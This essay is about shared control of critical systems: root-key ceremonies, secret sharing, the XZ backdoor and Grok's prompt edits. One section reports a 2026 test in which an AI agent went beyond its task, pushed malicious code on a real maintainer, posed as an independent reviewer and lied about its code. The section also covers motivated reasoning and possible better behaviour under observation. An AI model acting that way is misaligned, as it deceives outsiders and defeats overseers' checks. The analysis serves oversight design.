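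The 2016 report by the French accident investigator, the BEA, put much of its emphasis on Lubitz's health. It found that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, and that neither the doctor nor Lubitz told the airline. Lubitz had reason to fear losing his licence and his income. Since 2021, European rules have required airlines to arrange a psychological assessment of pilots before they start flying for the airline, and to offer a support programme in which pilots can confide in trained colleagues. Such a programme might have reached Lubitz months before the flight, but only if he had been willing to use it.

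## Splitting a key among several holders: the internet's root key

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, has protected the root key of the domain name system with k-of-n control since 2010. Any three of the seven keyholders can use the key together, so it remains usable when a few are absent.

### What the root key protects

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. A forged answer could send someone who typed their bank's name to a criminal's copy of the site. To prevent this, a set of security extensions called DNSSEC lets the operator of each part of the system sign its records with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

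The person checking also needs to know that the public key is genuine. *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wijayatunga, 2026) explains that each level vouches for the one below it, so the root vouches for .com and .com vouches for example.com. There is no level above the root, so software makers build its public key into their products. Someone who stole the root's private key could vouch for a false .com. If they could also intercept a victim's traffic, the victim's software would accept forged addresses as genuine.

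ICANN shares the work with Verisign, a US company. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign runs a working key, which signs most of the root's records, and ICANN runs the root key, which signs only the keys themselves. Verisign cannot start using a new working key without ICANN's signature. Because the root key signs so little, ICANN can keep it locked away for most of the year.

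### A signing ceremony

IANA, the ICANN affiliate that manages the root key, usually takes it out four times a year for what it calls a ceremony. The ceremonies alternate between El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site stores the key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without revealing it. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) describes fingerprint and retina scanners at the entrance, and participants locked in a metal cage for two to three hours.

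The site has two safes, one holding the security modules and a laptop, and the other holding deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the modules. A different person controls access to each element, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by a participating volunteer.

These volunteers are called crypto officers. Each site has seven, and at least three must attend. They open their deposit boxes with metal keys brought from home, take out their smart cards and insert them into the module one at a time. The module then signs the working keys for the next quarter. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three officers to stay while the module is active. Afterwards the equipment goes back into the safes in numbered, tamper-evident bags. The policy also publishes the PIN for every smart card, 11223344, so security depends on who can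 reach the cards.

The 14 officers on IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* page come from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. They must not be affiliated with ICANN, IANA or Verisign. A government or employer that pressured one of them would probably have little influence over the others. The job is demanding for a volunteer. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* calls for one or two trips a year, background checks every five years, and readiness to fly to an emergency ceremony on 48 to 72 hours' notice.

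The officers also witness the ceremony, and anyone else can too, because IANA publishes the script and streams the ceremony live. Small departures from the script are common. One officer told LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without any in the officer's two years in the role. Outside auditors have given the root key a clean report 16 times in a row, according to IANA (2026). These reports are good evidence that staff follow the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would stop a capable thief.

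The three-of-seven requirement can also be bypassed, because the smart cards never leave IANA's buildings. The officers take home only the keys to the boxes that hold the cards, and a locksmith can drill a box open. *Root KSK Updates*, a 2020 presentation by Davies, the head of IANA, says the sites are designed so that staff can operate in a disaster without the minimum number of officers. The requirement should stop a lone employee. A large enough group of staff could get around it, but they would leave damaged boxes and broken seals for the officers to find at the next ceremony.

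ICANN replaced the root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. The first change, in 2018, came a year late because of puzzling data about whether the world's software was ready. This time IANA published the new key 21 months in advance. JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, wrote in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

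### How to split a secret

During a ceremony, the root key is in one piece inside the module, and the smart cards only switch the module on. IANA does split the key that protects the root key's backups. Seven other volunteers each hold a share, and any five of them can rebuild the key. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests keeping a share in a deposit box at a local bank, or somewhere equivalent.

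In 1979, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better way to split a key than cutting it into pieces. If a key were cut into seven pieces, all seven holders would be needed to reassemble it, and anyone with six pieces would have only the last one to guess.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The method uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again at 0, much as hours start again on a clock. Whoever makes the shares picks a random number from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

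y = 5 + 3x (modulo 11)

The secret is the value of y when x is 0. Each person receives a different point on the line:

| Holder | x | 5 + 3x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the secret. From the first holder's point to the second's, y goes from 8 to 0, so the slope is −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the first point gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5.

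One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 8 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if it were 1, the slope would be 7; and if it were 10, the slope would be 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so the holder can only guess, even with a faster computer. In ordinary arithmetic, with a slope of zero or more, a holder with a share of 8 could rule out every secret above 8.

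A higher threshold needs a curve with more bends. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola gives a threshold of three. A threshold of five needs a curve with powers of x up to x⁴. Real systems also use a prime far larger than 11.

Shamir's method is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the whole secret then exists in one place. Whoever controls the machine they use could copy it. IANA's procedures rebuild the backup key inside a hardware security module, which reduces this risk but requires trusting the module.

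### The odds with seven holders

Suppose that each of seven holders has a 1 percent chance of being compromised over some period, independently of the others, and that an attacker needs any three. There are 35 ways to choose three people from seven, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is

35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.36 in 100,000

The cases with four or more bring the total to about 3.4 in 100,000.

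Suppose also that each holder is absent 10 percent of the time. The group cannot act if five or more are away at once, which happens about 1.8 times in 10,000. The same calculation for other arrangements gives:

| Holders needed | Attacker gets enough | Group cannot act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001 percent | 27 percent |
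| 3 of 7 | 0.0034 percent | 0.018 percent |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0000002 percent | 2.6 percent |

Requiring three of seven holders does well on both counts, but it is about 34 times as easy to compromise as three of three, because the spare holders give an attacker 35 possible trios to target instead of one. Requiring five of seven suits a backup that IANA may never need, because a thief would find it extremely hard to collect enough shares and a delay while the holders travel would matter less.

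All these figures assume independence. Now add a 0.1 percent chance of a single event that compromises everyone, such as a hidden flaw in the security modules. With three of seven, the chance of a breach becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000034) ≈ 0.00103

or about 1 in 970. This is some 30 times the earlier figure, and the shared event accounts for 97 percent of it. Raising the threshold to five of seven would only reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000. An organisation in this position gains almost nothing from more holders or a higher threshold, and should work on the shared event, for instance by buying modules from two manufacturers and requiring both to take part.

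### A jammed safe and a pandemic

Absences can also have a shared cause, and IANA faced two such causes within ten weeks. On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, technicians in El Segundo were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was withdrawing the old model. They replaced the first lock without trouble. The second lock accepted the correct combination, but its bolt did not move.

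A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe, slowed by the lock's defences against burglars. The ceremony began on the evening of Saturday 15 February (16 February in universal time), four days late by Davies's count. It was the first delay in ten years.

All seven officers together could not have opened the safe, but having spare officers did help with the delay. Officers normally come for two days, and according to APNIC's account, three were able to stay on, which was exactly the minimum. IANA could have moved the ceremony to Virginia, but that site has its own seven officers, so different people would probably have had to travel. The delay was harmless because IANA works well ahead. The ceremony was to sign the working keys for April to June, and there were still about six weeks before they were needed. IANA fitted a new lock and revised its procedures for this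 kind of maintenance to make the work easier for outsiders to follow.

Then the coronavirus pandemic kept nearly all the officers at home. Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* includes Davies's account of the April ceremony, in which four officers gave their credentials to IANA staff, who stood in for them while they took part by video. According to The Register, the officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material and posted them in tamper-evident bags, which were to stay sealed until the officers could see them on camera. Staff signed nine months of keys instead of three. Only one more ceremony took place before October 2021.

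For that ceremony, everyone who used the officers' keys worked for the organisation the officers were supposed to check. The officers could have noticed anything wrong and raised the alarm, but they could not have withheld their keys. IANA had good reason to go ahead, because if the signatures had expired, software that checks them would have rejected answers from the root, and name lookups would have failed around the world.

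Emergency exceptions like this need clear limits, because someone who wants to avoid a safeguard may declare an emergency to do so. Davies acknowledged before the ceremony that the conditions for operating without enough officers "have not been well defined". IANA has since tightened part of its policy, which now allows staff to make signatures far in advance only if Verisign consents and executives at both organisations approve. But the required condition, that "reasonable concerns exist" about holding later ceremonies, is still rather vague.

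IANA also considered opening sites outside the United States. That would reduce dependence on one country's borders, but Davies pointed out that each new site is another place to defend and that sites used less often give an intruder more time to work unnoticed.

### The cryptologists' lost election

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the people who design such systems, could not decrypt the result of its own election. Members had voted for a month to fill seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*. Their voting system, Helios, encrypts the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. According to the association's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), all three trustees had to contribute so that no two could collude to read people's votes.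 One of them had irretrievably lost their part in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

Nobody could decrypt the tally, because good encryption cannot be forced open without the key. The association voided the election and had to hold it again.

The cryptography worked as intended. The designers had not planned for an ordinary human failure, although Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had warned the year before that human trustees "rarely have a clear understanding of their responsibilities". Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the association has lowered the requirement to two of the three trustees. According to DIGIT, the association also wrote clearer procedures for trustees and appointed a replacement for the trustee who lost the key and resigned.

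The new rule gives up some secrecy. If each trustee has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that enough of them can read the votes rises from 1 in a million to about 3 in 10,000. If each also has a 1 percent chance of losing their key, the chance of losing the result falls from 3 percent to about 3 in 10,000. This is probably a good trade because respected colleagues are far more likely to lose a key than to conspire, even though the association can rerun an election but cannot undo a leak of votes.

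IANA takes more care over lost shares. Once a year, each of the seven people who hold a share of the backup key must prove that they still have it, so IANA can discover a loss while enough shares remain. It also keeps a pool of 12 vetted people ready to replace anyone who leaves.

### Signatures and judgements

A computer can tell whether a signature is correct. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, switched to a new working key. Koch (2026) explains in *5th of May getting in y/our way* that DENIC's security modules were using three different keys, so only a third of the signatures were right. Servers that check signatures rejected the bad ones without anyone having to debate whether they were valid, and their users could not reach many German sites until DENIC restored the old key nearly four hours later.

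The root ceremony has the same clarity. Apart from a signature that proves IANA holds it, the root key may sign only the list of the root's public keys, and staff must confirm that the working keys on the list came from Verisign. An officer can follow the script, compare two strings of characters and object if they differ. The two-person rule requires each person to be able to recognise a wrong act, and here a volunteer from another country can do so after modest training.

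Several holders could share control of the key to an encrypted copy of an AI model's weights. They could also sign a model for release after checking that the file is identical to the one testers approved.

Whether the testers were right to approve it can't be checked the same way, because no string of characters shows that a model is safe to release or that an agent should have access to a hospital's computers. Seven honest and well-informed people could read the same test results and disagree. A k-of-n rule can guarantee that at least k of them consented, but not that they understood what they consented to. If all seven rely on one summary from the team that wants the release, they are much like a nurse who hears a colleague's answer before checking the dose.

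## A sole software maintainer under pressure: XZ Utils and a 2026 AI test

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and nearly every version of the Linux operating system includes it. In 2021 one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, decided what went into it. Within three years someone using the name Jia Tan had taken over much of Collin's work and hidden a backdoor in the program, which could have given its author secret access to many of the world's servers. Collin was tired and accepted help without being threatened, unlike the bank's keyholders whom the Belfast gang threatened.

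### How Collin came to share control

Russ Cox, a software engineer, reconstructed the events from public emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan first sent a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and Collin accepted several more over the following months. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's changes were taking too long. In May another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained a related program, and Collin apologised for being slow.

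The complaints continued in June, when Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy but suggested that Collin hand the program over, because "the community desires more". By the end of the month, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

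Kumar and Ens were probably fake. Cox found no trace of their email addresses elsewhere online, and both disappeared once Jia Tan had a larger role. But real users write to volunteers in much the same tone, so Collin had little reason to suspect them.

Control of the program changed in two steps:

| Period | Who could change the code | Who made the releases |
|---|---|---|
| Until late 2022 | Collin, who reviewed Jia Tan's proposals | Collin |
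| December 2022 to early 2023 | Collin or Jia Tan, each without the other's consent | Collin |
| From March 2023 | Collin or Jia Tan, each without the other's consent | Mainly Jia Tan |

From December 2022, a harmful change no longer had to get past Collin. Appointing a co-maintainer had doubled the number of people who could act alone, although it looked like a way of sharing responsibility. Whoever makes a release also decides what goes into the finished package, and Jia Tan's packages eventually contained material missing from the public code. Jia Tan also became the contact for a Google service that tests open-source programs for bugs, so its warnings would have gone to the attacker.

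### The people who checked after Collin

Other people still had to agree before the backdoor could reach ordinary servers. Linux comes in editions called distributions, such as Debian and Fedora, and the developers of each one choose which version of a program to include. Jia Tan released the first backdoored version of XZ Utils on 24 February 2024 and began lobbying these developers to include it.

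Richard Jones, a Fedora developer, later wrote that Jia Tan had spent weeks urging him to adopt the new version of XZ Utils for its "great new features". The two had also worked together on an error that Jones later learned was caused by the backdoor. At Debian, an account named Hans Jansen asked for the latest version, and other unknown accounts supported the request. Debian added it to its development edition two days later.

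XZ had competent second approvers who did their jobs. When something looked odd, they asked the person who knew the code best, which is normally sensible.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor although he had no role in developing or approving XZ. He was measuring the performance of a test machine when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. The distributions quickly withdrew the backdoored versions, which had reached mainly test and development editions. The discovery took luck as well as skill, because Freund might not have noticed a backdoor that ran a little faster.

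### An AI agent tries it in four days

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well several of them could hack. It asked each agent to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the testers had deliberately left the agents connected to the real internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. They had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, incorrect instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although it misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

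AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

In the worst run, the agent wrongly concluded that a small open-source project would give it a way into the target. It submitted malicious code to the project and pressed the maintainer to accept it. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, spotted the danger and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent then altered the code, argued with Demir and said the harmful part was left over from private testing. The agent also used a second account to pose as an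 independent reviewer who had found the change useful.

Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt himself when both accounts disagreed with him. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The maintainer refused the change. "This crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception," the researcher Lukasz Olejnik said in a report carried by Carrier Management (2026).

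AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Its security team noticed the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when it saw unusual traffic leaving a test system.

The AI test closely resembles the XZ case, except that the people behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on one maintainer. An AI agent can keep up several identities with little effort, and many agents could work on different maintainers at once. Some maintainers already face pressure from AI agents outside such tests. In February, Willison (2026) described an apparently autonomous agent that published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular charting library, after he rejected its code.

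### What happened in the replays

AISI (2026) later investigated the incident as a failure of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as intended and respects its limits. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its code, this time with a simulated internet. They added up to 16 clarifications to the agent's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test.

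With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it continued in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25 replays.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor arguments. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many real programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that rewarding task completion in training encourages it, though their evidence for that cause is indirect.

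This is a serious problem for anyone who supervises an agent by questioning it, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer about an attack and then carry it out. Reading its reasoning might not be enough either. In a separate incident, the model's reasoning made its misconduct look acceptable, so Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed it.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The rate was 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, two later Anthropic models. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this rise.

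Both trends are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 percent of runs that someone might be testing its alignment. The later Anthropic models did so much more often, so some of their improvement may be better behaviour under observation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and it might act differently if it treated them as real.

### How far AI can persuade one person

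Experiments suggest that Demir's self-doubt was not unusual. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an online quiz experiment with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while chatting with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. When arguing for a wrong answer, the model succeeded about 46 percent of the time and the human persuaders about 35 percent, even though the humans could earn a bonus for persuading. Quiz takers whom the model tried to mislead scored about 15 percentage points lower than people who answered alone.

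Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments on political opinions for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 issues. On a scale of 0 to 100, a conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on average, and by about 16 when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. Supplying a lot of information worked best, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The share of inaccurate claims also rose, from 16 percent on average to 30 percent in the most persuasive setup.

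People seem harder to persuade when they already know the subject and have made up their minds. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to an AI before the 2024 presidential election. The AI moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

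None of these experiments tested a trained overseer deciding whether to approve a dangerous act. A quiz taker has a few minutes and no way to check the answer, whereas an overseer can run a test, consult the logs or wait until next week. It is also much easier to change someone's stated opinion than to get them to break a rule when they could be fired for it. The 46 percent figure would be far too high for a careful engineer with good tools.

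But the experiments involved short conversations with a single persuader. An attacker can keep trying for months and needs to succeed only once. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, as does asking one approver after another. If an overseer wrongly approved 1 percent of bad requests, 69 independent attempts would give the attacker an even chance of at least one approval.

Real attempts are not independent, because a sensible overseer becomes more suspicious after the first few. But the overseer may also tire, as Collin did. Limiting how often someone can resubmit a rejected request would help, as would including the full history of refusals with each new attempt.

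### A second approver in the same conversation

Through its second account, the agent claimed to have done what an independent reviewer does. If the project had accepted approval from any two users, the agent could have provided both. Requiring several approvers protects a project only to the extent that it can verify they are real, separate people who are entitled to approve. The internet's root key is better protected in this respect because IANA knows its officers and meets them in person.

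Suppose instead that the second approver is a genuine colleague who reads the same discussion, with the same confident explanations and the same apparent support from users. Demir was in roughly this position and was nearly convinced. A second reader still helps somewhat, since one may notice what the other missed, but q in p × q could be high. Jones had the same difficulty at Fedora, where the person who explained the strange error to him was the one who had caused it.

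Freund and Demir succeeded because they used evidence the attacker did not control. Freund timed the logins and Demir ran the code, so neither had to decide who was telling the truth. Similarly, an overseer judging an AI agent's request could examine records the agent cannot edit before reading its explanation. Using another AI model as an adviser is less safe if it shares the agent's weaknesses. Demir's helper was also a Claude model, so his own test was an important part of the check.

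The most useful second check for XZ would have been a routine one, in which someone other than Jia Tan rebuilt each release from the public code and compared the result with the published package. This would probably have exposed the extra material without anyone having to judge Jia Tan's character. It would not have caught a backdoor written openly into the code, which still requires a reviewer who understands the code.

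Many small projects have no second person to ask for approval. Where one exists, the extra approval takes time, and Kumar and Ens complained about slow approval. A project may therefore need someone other than its exhausted maintainer to answer such complaints. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, disclosed that it had received a similar series of emails asking it to give control of a popular project to people who had barely worked on it. A council handled the requests and gave none of the senders privileged access.

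## Grok: one employee's edit and one owner's opinions

One line in Grok's system prompt can change its answers, whereas taking over XZ Utils took years. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line instructing Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had meant to help and had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. Because xAI let users read the prompt, some found the line and complained, and the company removed it. Babuschkin said this showed that "the system is working as it should". But outsiders caught the change only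 after it was live, because no one else at xAI had to approve it.

### The edit of 14 May 2025

Three months later, Grok began answering unrelated questions on Musk's social network, X, with remarks about "white genocide", the claim that white South African farmers face genocidal violence. Musk has promoted the claim, which journalists, courts and human rights groups dispute. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes one such reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports another, to a question about a picture of a dog. When people complained that the answers were off topic, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

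xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces. It said that at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI also admitted that someone had circumvented its existing code review, in which a colleague is supposed to check an edit before it takes effect. Review at xAI was therefore something an employee could skip, which two-party authorization would have prevented.

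The company promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the person responsible, give a motive or explain how the edit got past review. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes a sceptical reaction, with people asking why one company had so many rogue employees and pointing to its owner's politics. A Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether the culprit was Musk, and it replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". A chatbot can't know who edited its prompt, so this isn't evidence. But it is true that an owner rarely needs to evade the reviewers.

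The edit may also have changed Grok's answers on unrelated subjects. On 15 May Grok questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because Grok had reportedly received a broad instruction to doubt "mainstream narratives". xAI also attributed the answer to the unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. If so, even a reviewer who read the edit carefully might not have foreseen all its effects.

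### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinion

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a disputed question. The data scientist Jeremy Howard was the first to document this. He asked about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 citations in the response, or 84 percent, referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

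In *Grok*, the independent researcher Simon Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription to try it himself. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict. On his first attempt, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it ran five searches and produced a long comparison of the two sides. The news agency AFP found that Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. When AFP asked about New York's mayoral election, Grok wrote that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict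 with Elon's vision".

Willison looked for an instruction that would explain the searches. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The system prompt called for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it often looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its own opinion.

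On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, xAI had said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This suggests that xAI also thought the cause lay in the model's weights.

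### What prompt review can catch

The May edit and the July searches both made Grok's answers follow one person's wishes or opinions, but they call for different safeguards:

| | Edit of 14 May | Searches for Musk's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the behaviour | An unauthorised line in the prompt | Apparently the model's own inference |
| Would compulsory review have stopped it? | Yes, if the reviewer was honest and attentive | No, because there was no edit to review |
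| Would a published prompt have revealed it? | Yes, if the public copy updated at once | No |

Users discovered the behaviour because Grok 4 displayed the searches it ran. A published prompt could have falsely reassured people about those searches, since they would have seen an instruction to consult all sides.

Testing before release would have been a better safeguard. Suppose that Grok consulted Musk's posts for only 10 percent of disputed questions. A tester who asked 41 such questions and checked the searches would miss the behaviour entirely with probability

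0.9⁴¹ ≈ 1.3 percent

if the answers were independent. The tester would also have to think of looking for it, and would need enough authority to delay a release over it.

### Accident or design

There is good evidence that nobody designed the searches. They appeared openly on the screen, and someone trying to slip Musk's views into Grok's answers would probably have hidden them. They also varied with small changes in wording. The same habit of looking itself up led to results that xAI plainly did not want, as when users asked Grok 4 for its surname and it searched the web and found a viral joke in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

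The main reason to suspect this was deliberate is that Musk had been publicly demanding different answers. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". Its answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted more than half of the answers to the right. In May, for example, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 6 July, which encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. A business version without these instructions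 gave much more neutral answers, so most of the slant probably came from the prompt.

Those edits were deliberate, and some came after Musk complained. Review would not have prevented them, because the reviewers worked for Musk, who wanted the change. But the edits don't show that anyone told Grok 4 to search for his posts. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the prompt did not give Musk full control over them.

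The innocent explanation for the searches is more likely, but outsiders can't confirm it because xAI had published little about how it trained the model. The training could have rewarded agreement with Musk either by accident or on purpose. If a designer tried to hide such a loyalty, it would be harder to find.

The behaviour was accidental, but while it lasted, Musk could affect Grok's answers to strangers by posting his opinion on X, without giving an order or editing the prompt. His account had become a control point, and anyone who broke into it could have influenced Grok's answers in the same way.

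### The published prompts

xAI did put its prompts on GitHub, and people read them. Over the July 4 weekend, it added instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them. By 8 July users were already citing the new instructions as evidence of a rightward tilt, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

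That same day, Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on X. Willison first blamed the two new instructions. But xAI investigated and blamed other lines, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. The incomplete copy had led an expert to blame the wrong lines. He urged xAI to publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. This would also help against a rogue employee, who has no reason to update a public copy by hand.

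Editing the system prompt is only one way to change a chatbot's answers. After xAI removed the line that one employee had added in February, Grok did not return to its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump. The Decoder suspects that xAI was using other methods, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those methods as well.

The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, made a different objection to blaming the prompt. He argued that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models into racism or praise of Nazism, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. This is probably overstated, but one person with access to the prompt can do less damage if training makes the model refuse such instructions.

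Publishing system prompts is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and lets thousands of strangers look for mistakes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that only two of eight developers, xAI and Anthropic, published the prompts for their leading systems. Even Anthropic's version left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in their model reports, and comparing that prompt with the public version could reveal a discrepancy.

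xAI's collection was still public about a year after the company created it, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. But in 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, so he apparently no longer counted xAI.

### Review, monitoring and later incidents

Grok made the antisemitic posts less than two months after xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring. In a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), 14 senators and two House members wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. A monitoring team might reasonably miss one bad reply among millions, but it should have noticed a hundred similar ones in an hour.

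The lawmakers, from both parties, also asked xAI to say by 11 August 2025 which checks it had introduced after May to stop employees changing prompts without review. xAI's May statement had given no details. The company did not blame the July posts on a rogue employee, but that is only weak evidence that the new checks worked, because an unauthorised edit with less obvious effects might go unnoticed.

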